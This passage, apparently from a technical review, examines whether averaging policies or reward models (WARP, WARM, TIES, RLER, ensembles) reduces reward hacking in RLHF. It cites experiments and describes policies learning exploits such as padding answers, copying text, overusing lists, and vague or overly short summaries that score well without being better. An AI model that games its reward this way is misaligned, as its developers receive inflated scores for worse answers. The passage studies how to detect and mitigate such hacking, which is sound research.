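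McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured cosines of this size between two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B trained on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. One copy trained on the easiest tasks and the other on the next level up, and both earned reward for the share of hidden tests they passed. The cosine between their task vectors rose from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth. Random updates of the same shape gave a cosine below 0.0001, and two checkpoints from one run gave about 0.8. The two copies' updates therefore overlapped slightly, but more than random updates would, and the overlap grew with training.

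The agents solved 21 and 23 of the 168 test tasks, a difference well within chance, but they had only 10 solved tasks in common. Their behaviour therefore differed despite their similar success rates. An experimenter has to compare two runs' responses to establish whether they share an exploit, because neither the angle nor the average score can establish this.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared two decision-making models with their average. The two models were trained without reinforcement learning, using the same recipe but different seeds, and they disagreed on 9.5 percent of test decisions. Their average differed from each of them on 5.2 percent and was not measurably more accurate. Averaging could do little here because the two models already agreed on more than 90 percent of decisions.

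Policies trained on the same reward can still turn out different. In *CHORUS* (2026), policies learned to write test programs for chip designs and were rewarded for how much of a design each program exercised. They trained on the same designs but reached their targets on different designs. The policies had started from different stages of fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

### Going back towards the start, and repeating

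Interpolating back towards the initial weights weakens every exploit, whether or not the runs share it. If η is 0.3 and the linear approximation holds, every change in log-probability shrinks to 30 percent. The table continues the example of an exploit that training makes four times as common, with a 90-degree angle between the task vectors.

| Stage | Exploit both runs learned | Exploit one run learned |
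|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 4 and 4 | 4 and 1 |
| After spherical interpolation | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| After interpolating back with η = 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Interpolating back toward the starting policy weakens useful behaviour in the same proportion as the exploits, so it works like a heavier KL penalty. A developer who stopped here would have a cautious policy with only a trace of either exploit.

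In WARP's next round of training, both runs start from a policy in which the shared exploit is 1.8 times as common as it was originally. The factor would be 2.7 with η at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The runs will sample the exploit more often, so training has more chances to reinforce it. Ramé and colleagues tried both values of η for the second round. The larger value gave a better trade-off at high KL divergence, and the smaller was better when the divergence was below 65.

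Repetition can also turn a run-specific exploit into a shared one. In the example, both new runs start from a policy in which the exploit that one run learned is now 1.3 times as common. Later merges average only the changes made since the start of their own round, so they can't dilute it. Further training could remove it, but is more likely to strengthen it in both runs because the exploit earns more reward.

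A developer can undo some of this by moving the final model back towards the original reference policy instead of towards the policy from the start of the last round. Ramé and colleagues found that the two options gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, but they didn't compare how much hacking remained.

Their measurements of response length show that an exploit persisted through repeated merging. Responses grew longer as the KL divergence rose, and at the same divergence the policy from round 3 wrote longer responses than the one from round 1. The length bias therefore got worse between those rounds, even though the trade-off between reward and KL divergence improved. Merging policies trained on one reward model failed to remove the bias, but the experiment doesn't prove that merging made it worse, because it didn't include an unmerged policy trained for equally long.

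Ramé and colleagues reduced length bias by merging a policy trained with a length penalty, which made its responses much shorter, with one trained without the penalty. The merged policy also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Averaging can therefore weaken an exploit when one of the averaged policies lacks it. But here, that policy lacked the exploit because the researchers already knew about it and had changed the reward to discourage it.

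*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) provides a better test of interpolating back because it measures a gold reward. It ran several rounds of RLHF and compared starting points for the next round. The gold reward fell further when training continued from an overoptimized policy. It improved steadily when the policy was interpolated back towards the original fine-tuned model, but neither option fully caught up with restarting from that model. This would be expected if interpolation removes part of the damage and the rest carries over to the next round.

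### RLER: pooling rewards, then merging policies

Another method trains several policies on one reward signal that they produce themselves. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning without correct answers to check against. In the simplest version, a policy answers a question several times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct. If the policy is confidently wrong, it earns reward for the mistake and becomes more confident. It can therefore increase its reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not its answers improve.

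Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers reduced accuracy more than failing to reward right ones. They tested this on arithmetic problems whose answers they knew but withheld from ordinary training. With majority voting alone, accuracy ended at 57.6 percent. It reached 96.0 percent when they corrected every reward given to a wrong answer, but only 74.8 percent when they corrected every reward wrongly denied to a right answer.

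RLER trains two or more policies from the same starting point, each on a different share of the questions. It pools the policies' answers to each question and presumes the majority answer is correct. When the pooled answers are less certain, it gives minority answers some reward too and updates the policies on fewer of the majority responses. At the end, it merges the policies into one.

Tan and colleagues knew the true answers, so they could separately test the effect of pooling. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the arithmetic problems, averaged over 16 attempts.

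| How answers earn reward | One policy | Ensemble of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward for the majority answer | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| Reward equal to the answer's frequency | 56.9 | 65.8 |
| Adaptive blend of the two | 63.2 | 69.6 |

Pooling raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Choosing which responses to train on raised it further, to 71.5, compared with 93.2 from training on the true answers. Here an ensemble reduced errors in the reward before they could affect the policies.

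There is much less evidence on merging. In an experiment on mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell when Tan and colleagues left out the merge, but they identify the ensemble as the most important component. They report that the merged model was at least about as accurate as the separate policies, with less variance. They did not measure how often the policies gave confident wrong answers before and after the merge. The RLER results therefore support pooling rewards during training, but provide little evidence on whether averaging finished policies removes behavior learned from a bad reward.

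The ensemble's advantage also shrank later in training. The pooled majority was more accurate than the average policy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points after 40 percent of training, and 2.1 points at the end. The policies may have come to make the same mistakes because they all learned from the same pool, but the gap could also have narrowed because the individual policies improved.

Pooling gave limited protection when the pooled majority was wrong. The average reward error, where 100 percent means completely wrong, was 65.5 percent when all responses entered the update. RLER's selection of responses reduced it to 50.5 percent.

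### How TIES treats a run-specific exploit

RLER merges its policies with TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge". For each policy, TIES first discards the smallest parameter changes. For each remaining parameter, it separately adds up the positive and negative changes across the policies and picks the sign with the larger total. It then averages only the changes with that sign.

Suppose one run raises a parameter by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.2. A plain average would raise it by 0.3, but TIES drops the smaller change and keeps the full 0.8. The result is also 0.8 if TIES had already trimmed the second run's change for being too small. TIES averages the changes only when both runs changed the parameter in the same direction.

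The TIES rule makes sense for combining models that learned different tasks, because it keeps each model's skill from being diluted, but it's a questionable way to cancel exploits. A large change that only one run made may encode an exploit unique to that run, and TIES tends to preserve such changes. It also keeps changes on which the runs agree, so it doesn't protect against shared exploits.

In practice, the choice of method may matter less than this suggests. McClendon merged his two agents once with TIES and once with a method that amplifies changes found in only one agent. The merged agents solved 14.3 and 15.5 percent of the test tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent trained on both sets of tasks together solved 16.1 percent. When measured more finely, by the share of tests passed in each task, the merged agents were closer to the average of the two original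 agents than to the better of them.

Merging also seems to preserve behaviour learned through reinforcement learning fairly well. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models that had each learned a different task. With TIES, the reinforcement learning models lost 7.1 percent of their performance on average, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 19 percent. With plain averaging, the losses were 17 and 22 percent. These results give no reason to expect that merging would remove exploits.

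### Averaging before or during reinforcement learning

Some methods use an averaged model to guide training instead of averaging finished policies. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) averaged two supervised fine-tuned models and used the result as the reference policy for the KL penalty. The policy could then move further from its reference without becoming unstable, and it reached higher rewards than with an ordinary reference. Averaging the reference could dilute quirks that one of the fine-tuned models had picked up. But it can't cancel exploits that the policy learns later, and letting the policy move further from its reference gives it more room to find them.

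*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used TIES to average earlier checkpoints of a single run, and used the merged model as a teacher for the current policy. In a card game where the policy had to combine numbers to make 24, the best version succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for an earlier method with GPT-4o as the teacher.

The policy can improve its KL divergence from the teacher only by matching the teacher more closely, so Wei and colleagues call this signal "almost unhackable". But if the run has already learned an exploit, the merged teacher may contain it too, and the policy will score well for imitating it. Successive checkpoints of one run inherit whatever exploits it has already learned, whereas separate runs may learn different ones.

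Developers also average models straight after pretraining. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small released language model. Its developers trained three copies of one pretrained model on 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, with different data orders and learning rates. The plain average of the three did better on the MATH-500 benchmark than any single copy, scoring 80.2 percent when it reasoned before answering. The developers released this average alongside the base checkpoint from which post-training started. The three copies had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether averaging cancels reward hacking or preserves it.

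## Averaging reward models whose errors differ

WARP's policies were all trained on one reward model, so averaging them was unlikely to correct that model's errors. Separately trained reward models make partly different errors, so their average should be harder to exploit. Researchers have tested averaging reward models more thoroughly than averaging policies, usually with a gold reward that shows when hacking begins.

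### How the gold reward rises and falls

In the standard experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because tracking a policy's true quality throughout training takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

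They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone: it samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward gained since the start. The curves that fitted best were

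best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how soon the gains turn into losses. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance, it has returned to its starting value. Halving b therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold reward at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

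Larger reward models had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's size hardly affected a, so a larger model helped almost entirely by making the decline later and gentler. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. At a given distance, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

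They also suggest what kind of error lies behind each coefficient. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with a high proxy reward then means choosing partly for noise, and the gold reward rises by only a fixed share of the rise in the proxy:

share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. Averaging five proxies with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises the share to 83 percent. But this kind of noise can only slow the rise of the gold reward, not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and therefore most of b, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

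Averaging reward models reduces their independent noise. Whether it also delays the fall in true reward depends on whether separately trained models make errors on the same unfamiliar responses.

### Five seeds, three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a similar setup and open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which determined the order of the data and the initial values of the layer that outputs the score. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

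When they optimized against each of the five reward models separately, the gold reward fell with some and not with others. The usual check, loss on held-out preferences, would not have identified the models that avoided overoptimization, because one of them had the worst loss. At least some of the fall therefore came from chance variation in reward model training, and averaging can reduce that kind of error.

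Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways:

- The mean rule takes their average.
- Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

The scores in this example are invented, with λ at 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
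|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Better answer that one model underrates | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.7 |

The mean reduces the one model's error from 8 points to 1.6, but that still puts the bad answer ahead of the sound one. An optimizer that tries thousands of responses is likely to find errors this large. The worst-case rule rejects the bad answer, as it does whenever at least one model doesn't overrate it. It also rejects the better answer, because one low score is enough for rejection. The uncertainty-weighted rule ranks all three correctly here, although a large enough λ would make it reject the better answer too.

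The two conservative rules also need scores on a common scale. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so one reward model's scores might all be ten points lower than the others'. This wouldn't affect the ranking under the mean rule, but under the worst-case rule that model's score would always be the lowest, so the ensemble would use only that model's scores.

### What the ensembles gained

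With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They raised final gold reward by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with flipped ones. The gain with flipped labels is probably so large because overoptimization had lowered the single models' results. With flipped labels, the answers the ensembles chose beat the single models' choices in only about 58 percent of individual comparisons.

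The mean rule still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the conservative rules showed none in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it, even over 10,000 steps. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

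Plain averaging did worst with the smallest, 7-million-parameter reward models. After reinforcement learning with flipped labels, the policy trained on their mean score beat policies trained on single reward models in 50.8 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The policy trained with the worst-case rule won 57.9 percent, and the one trained with the uncertainty-weighted rule won 59.0 percent.

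Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement among the five reward models during training. Under the mean rule, the variance of their scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with flipped ones. The policy was moving towards responses that some reward models scored much higher than others did, as it would if it were exploiting the errors of one or two members. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the variance grew by only about 20 percent with flipped labels. Averaging had therefore diluted the run-specific errors, but further optimization then exploited what remained of them.

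Most of the benefit came from the first few reward models. Performance improved noticeably from three to four models, but little from four to five.

In one sample, a policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right one, then used a familiar exploit, padding its answer by repeating several times that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained with the conservative ensemble rules repeated themselves less, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

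### Why this test suits ensembles

The gold model wrote the labels, so they were correct by definition until the researchers flipped some at random. Unlike the shortcuts tired annotators take, these flips favoured no particular kind of answer. If the gold model itself overrated long answers, that preference would count as correct in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues point out that their own experiments have the same gap, capturing the mismatch between the reward model and the labels but not between the labels and what people want. They also warn that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones because reward models may be substantially correlated.

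The choice of ensemble members also matters. The five proxies differed only in their seed, so the experiment measured how well an ensemble removes the effects of the seed. They still shared the same small size, pretrained starting point and flipped labels. The gold model was larger and could expose some of the resulting errors. But the most worrying shared error, a bias in human preferences, could not enter the data.

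Ramé and colleagues tried labels from a gold model while developing WARM and found that the labels changed how much the reward models differed. Partly for this reason, they used labels from a large language model in their main experiments. These labels can carry the language model's systematic bias rather than that of human annotators.

### WARM: one reward model from several

WARM averages the weights of its reward models into a single model, so it runs only one model on every response, where an ensemble of five runs five. To keep the members close enough for averaging, Ramé and colleagues started them all from the same pretrained model and gave them the same initial output layer. They varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some members also started from different checkpoints of the earlier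 supervised fine-tuning.

To a first approximation, averaging parameters gives the same reward model as averaging scores. The two methods differ on features that only a fraction p of the runs learn. Such a feature keeps strength p when scores are averaged but, by the formula given earlier, only p² when parameters are averaged. The p is squared because the simplified model detects features in one layer and assigns them weights in a second, and averaging parameters reduces both the detection and the weight to a fraction p of their original strength. With L layers, the feature's strength would be p to the power L.

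Ramé and colleagues argue that this should help with wrong labels. A reward model can fit a wrong label only by memorising something peculiar to that example, and each run tends to do this in its own way. They tested the idea by flipping 25 percent of the training labels and averaging pairs of reward models both ways:

| Data | Weight average compared with score average |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | agrees with the wrong labels far less often |
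| Training pairs with correct labels | slightly less accurate |
| Held-out pairs from the same source | about equal or better |
| Summaries written by other policies | more accurate |

The weight average memorised less and did better on unfamiliar text, which fits the argument. The gain was small, however. In one typical pair, both kinds of average scored around 71 percent on unfamiliar text, less than a point apart. Randomly flipped labels are also the easiest label errors for this method to handle, because no simple feature predicts them, whereas nearly every run would learn a bias toward length.

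### The 79.4 percent win rate and the late collapse

The main test of WARM used policies that summarised Reddit posts. Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on summaries from other policies, and averaged the best six. They trained one policy on this average for 3,500 steps and another on the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. The first policy's summaries won 79.4 percent of comparisons with the second's.

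The same language model labelled the preference data and judged these comparisons. Any bias it had towards certain summaries would have shaped the reward models and then favoured the policy that best satisfied that bias. The win rate shows that WARM recovered the judge's preferences better than a single reward model did, but it is less certain that people would have preferred the WARM policy's summaries by the same margin.

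As a second, more independent measure, Ramé and colleagues tracked the score of a control, a larger reward model with separate pretraining, throughout reinforcement learning. With a single reward model, the control score eventually collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and stayed high for longer, but it still collapsed late in training. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four extra members were less accurate.

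The collapse could mean that the members shared some errors, or that the policy had drifted so far that it could gain reward by exploiting even the diluted errors of individual members. In the experiment with clean labels, the KL divergence reached several hundred, far beyond the range of best-of-n. The results don't show which explanation is right, but either way, a developer who uses WARM still has to decide when to stop training.

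They also don't show whether weight averaging is better than a full-sized ensemble. Ramé and colleagues tested only an ensemble of two, to save compute. WARM with two members beat that ensemble in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### A guarantee, and the assumption behind it

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a policy that is optimal for the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They prove that if the reward models are right on average, the policy's gold reward approaches the best achievable under the same KL penalty as n grows. The expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using 100 times as many reward models cuts the bound on it to a tenth.

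The proof has two steps. Let J(r) be the gold reward earned by the ideal policy for a reward r, and let r* be the gold reward function. The first step shows that similar rewards lead to similarly good policies:

|J(r) − J(r*)| ≤ C · SD(r*) · ‖r − r*‖

SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and ‖r − r*‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards. Both are taken over responses from the reference policy. C is a constant that depends on the KL penalty and the range of the rewards.

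The second step applies this bound to the mean of the n reward models. Write Δᵢ for the error of reward model i, that is, rᵢ − r*. The expected squared error of the mean is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ E⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩

where ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ is the average product of two models' errors. The sum has n terms in which i and j are the same model and n(n − 1) terms in which they differ. The proof needs unbiased errors at exactly this point. If each error averages to zero over training runs, then independence makes every term with two different models vanish. The n remaining terms leave a squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the squared error of one model, and the square root gives the rate of 1/√n.

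Now suppose the errors don't average to zero, because every run tends towards the same bias B(x, y). Each term with two different models then contributes ‖B‖², and the expected squared error of the mean becomes

‖B‖² + v/n

where v is the variance of a single reward model around the biased average. More reward models shrink the second term but leave the first as it is. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the mean reward, with a single model's error set to 1:

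| Reward models | No shared bias | Shared bias makes up a quarter of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

With the shared bias, going from one reward model to five removes 37 percent of the error, and adding another 95 removes only 12 percent more of the original error. The policy still converges, but to the ideal policy for the biased average. Coste and colleagues found that four or five reward models are enough, which is compatible with a shared bias, although returns would diminish without one too.

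Even with unbiased errors, the guarantee is more informative about the rate of improvement than about its size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case value of C is about 7 when the KL penalty β is 1, but about 5 billion when β is 0.1, which makes the bound too large to be useful for a small ensemble. The bound grows this much because it measures errors on typical responses from the reference policy, while a policy with a weak penalty can concentrate on rare responses where the errors are much larger.

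Unbiasedness also requires the average over all possible training runs to equal the gold reward, and ordinary preference data may not contain enough information for that. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of annotators who compare reasoned answers only with other reasoned answers, and direct answers only with other direct ones. The data then don't determine how much better or worse one group is than the other, so adding ten points to every reasoned answer would fit the preferences equally well. Averaging can reduce the error if the gap between the groups comes from the seed, but will keep it if the gap comes from the pretrained model that all the runs start from.

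The paper contains no experiments on ensembles, so it explains the earlier results without adding new ones.

### Merging inside one reward model

More recent work averages components trained in a single run. In *UMM-RM*, first posted in 2025, Fu and Xue (2026) make eight copies of certain layers in one fine-tuned model. One copy, or "expert", is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training the model on human preferences, Fu and Xue average the eight experts' parameters to produce a reward model of ordinary size. The always-active expert receives 75 percent of the weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs divides the rest among the others.

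On TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), they compared this method with ensembles of four reward models trained with different seeds and with a WARM average of three reward models. Versions that activated four or six of the routed experts during training generally achieved higher gold reward than either alternative. The merged model ran as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, versus one for a single reward model and four for the ensemble.

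Hacking decreased but did not disappear. The gold reward still declined after its peak, although it ended well above where it did with an ordinary reward model. With six active experts, the gold reward peaked higher with the merged model but then declined, while with the unmerged version it generally kept rising. The gold model was larger but was trained on the same human preferences, so this test could easily miss a bias in those preferences.

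Fu and Xue's comparisons of finished policies also cast some doubt on conservative rules. A language model judged the comparisons. The six-expert version won 22.0 percent of them against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6 percent, with the rest tied. Against the worst-case ensemble, it won 28.3 percent and lost 11.5 percent. The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble but beat both conservative ensembles. These results suggest, though only indirectly, that the mean was the strongest of the three rules, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found. Fu and Xue's preference labels came from people and not from a gold model, so the ranking of the rules may depend on the source of the labels.

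The eight experts are a poor substitute for independent runs because they start as identical copies and train together on the same data. UMM-RM shows that averaging parameters within a reward model can make it harder to exploit, but it provides little evidence about errors that differ between runs.

### What carries over to policies

All these gains depend on the reward models making different errors. By the identity derived earlier, the geometric average of ideal policies, each trained on its own reward model, is the ideal policy for the mean reward. A developer can therefore expect similar gains from averaging policies only if each run uses a different reward model.

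Even with different reward models, averaging policies reproduces only the mean rule. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, this was the rule that still overoptimized with noisy labels. The conservative rules use the disagreement between reward models on each response, which an average discards. A worst-case rule for policies is possible in principle. If Zᵢ(x) is the constant that normalises policy i, the ideal policy for the lowest reward is

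π(y | x) ∝ minᵢ [Zᵢ(x) · πᵢ(y | x)]

This resembles giving each response the lowest probability that any policy gives it. But the constants differ between runs and are hard to compute for language models, so a developer can't simply take the minimum.

Whether averaging happens before or after policy training may also matter more in practice than in theory. If the reward models are averaged first, the policy never trains on the full error of any one of them. If each policy trains on its own reward model, it can exploit that model's errors at full strength before the policies are averaged. The identity assumes that every run reaches its ideal policy, and weight averaging also needs the policies to stay close together. Policies that have moved far apart by learning different exploits may meet neither condition. The experiments on reward models don't test this, because they average models that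 no policy has yet optimized against.

There is one common method in which every run does have its own reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the policy itself implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

If several DPO policies have the same β and reference policy, averaging their log-probabilities exactly averages their implied rewards. Ramé and colleagues make the corresponding argument about averaging the policies' parameters. DPO runs with different seeds would have partly different errors, as separately trained reward models do, but would share any bias in the preference data.

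DPO policies also overoptimize, so they too could gain from averaging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Ramé and colleagues cite strong benchmark results for averaged DPO policies, but those results don't show whether the averaged policy exploits the preference data less than its members did.

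## Exploits that every reward model rewarded

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a gold model labeled the preference data, so human biases could not enter it. Eisenstein and colleagues gave ensembles a harder test by training reward models on real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They then examined what the resulting policies had learned to write. Policies trained with ensembles wrote better answers than those trained with single reward models, but five exploits remained.

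### Agreement before optimization, disagreement after it

For each task, the researchers trained the 25 reward models described earlier at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. All were versions of T5, a family of language models from Google. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and another was to write an assistant's next reply in a dialogue. The reward models for both learned from human comparisons. The third task was to summarise news articles accurately. Its reward models learned from a dataset about whether one text supports another, so they scored only factual consistency.

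The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but their scores diverged under best-of-n selection. For each Reddit post, one of the largest reward models selected the summary it scored highest out of 64. The selected summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a randomly sampled summary under that model, 1.96 points higher under models that shared its pretraining seed, and 1.68 points higher under models with other pretraining seeds. The apparent gain was therefore about a quarter smaller when a differently pretrained model did the scoring, but only a ninth smaller when just the fine-tuning seed differed. The gap persisted in larger models.

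These figures can show only the errors where the models differ. If every model overrated the same summaries, the overrating would count as part of the confirmed gain.

### How much varied pretraining helped

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the models started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In a pretraining ensemble, each model was pretrained separately. The table gives win rates for summaries chosen from 64 candidates by the ensemble's mean score. A win means that T5-XXL, a larger reward model, scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy.

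| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

With the largest reward models, an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2.0 points over a single model, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds raised it by 4.7. The pretraining ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than the single model. Varying the pretraining mattered less in dialogue, where the win rates with 32 candidates were 77.9 percent for the single model, 80.5 percent for the fine-tuning ensemble and 81.6 percent for the pretraining ensemble.

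Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n does, and there the benefit could be much larger. The next table shows T5-XXL's average score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, again with the mean rule:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
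| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of ensemble hardly mattered when the penalty was strong. At the weakest penalty, the single model's policy collapsed, while the pretraining ensemble's policy kept most of its quality. But the pretraining ensemble also overoptimized, since its score fell from 1.75 to 1.22 when the penalty was halved. In T5-XXL's scores, pretraining ensembles showed this decline only with the smallest reward models.

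Conservative rules gave little extra protection. The mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. With the largest reward models and varied pretraining, the lowest-score rule won 88.3 percent of summary comparisons, against 90.0 percent for the mean. The scale problem from the previous section doesn't explain this, because the researchers had added a training term that pulled the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. Coste and colleagues had found conservative rules most useful when random label errors made the reward models disagree, but these rules can't help with an error that all the models make.

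### The five exploits

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the policies' outputs with the preference data and with the starting policy. They used reward models with 770 million parameters and the most diverse kind of ensemble, with five pretraining seeds. They trained one policy on the ensemble's mean score and separate policies on the individual members.

After training on the ensemble, the dialogue policy used lists in about half of its replies. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8 percent of the preferred replies and about 8 percent of the rejected ones, so a developer who checked the data for a bias towards lists would have found none.

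Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. In this case, the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but both were much shorter than those the policy learned to write.

**Copying.** The same policy copied longer passages from the posts, doubling the length of the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post. Annotators had slightly preferred summaries that copied more, and training turned this preference into regular copying.

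**Brevity.** Training for factual consistency, by contrast, quickly made the news summaries shorter. A short summary contains fewer claims, so the reward model has fewer chances to detect one that the article doesn't support.

The news summaries also became vaguer and included far fewer numbers. One article is about a 37-year-old former footballer who denied fraud charges along with three brothers aged 42, 44 and 50. A summary that mentions only "a former footballer" can't get any of these ages wrong.

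Unlike the others, the two exploits in the news task come from rewarding factual consistency alone. Even a perfect judge of consistency would give full marks to a short, vague summary, as long as it was true, so averaging reward models trained to judge consistency could not remove these exploits, however many models were used. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of either kind gave only small improvements on the task because all the models led to the same simple strategy.

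The researchers picked these five changes because they were dramatic, so the list doesn't show what share of all exploits an ensemble leaves in place. Longer summaries also aren't always worse. T5-XXL gave the summarisation policy its best score, 2.04, at the weak KL penalty of 0.01, where length and copying had doubled, compared with 1.85 at a penalty of 0.03. But T5-XXL may have had the same bias toward long, copied text. When the researchers repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, the judge that was not trained on the preference data, they found more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

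### What the members' own policies learned

The policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble drifted in the same direction as the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Summaries grew substantially longer under every reward model, while in the news task every policy wrote shorter outputs with fewer numbers. These policies learned the same exploits even though each had its own reward model, with its own pretraining and fine-tuning seed, which is the setup where averaging policies ought to work best.

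A mixture of these policies would average their behaviour and so keep the exploits. For the geometric average, the identity derived earlier lets us use a policy trained on the reward models' mean score as a useful estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues trained such a policy, and it padded, copied and made lists. The estimate is rough because they did not average the policies trained on each reward model, and real policies fall short of the ideal. It is still some of the closest evidence available on how averaging would affect exploits that differently trained reward models share.

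The share of lists rose to about 50 percent for only three of the five members, yet it also rose to about 50 percent for the ensemble. The mean score makes this possible because it keeps three-fifths of any bonus that three of the five members award. If lists had stayed at 8 percent for the other two members, a mixture of the five policies would use lists 33 percent of the time. The geometric average would use them about 27 percent of the time, if all lists count as one response and everything else as another. Either way, averaging would leave more than three times as many lists as the human data contained. The ensemble's policy used lists more often than either estimate, perhaps because the other two members also liked lists to some degree.

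Using the lowest score from the ensemble could in principle block an exploit like adding lists, since a reward model that gives no bonus for lists would keep the lowest score from rising. It could not block padding, which raised the score from every reward model.

### Why the members agree so far from the data

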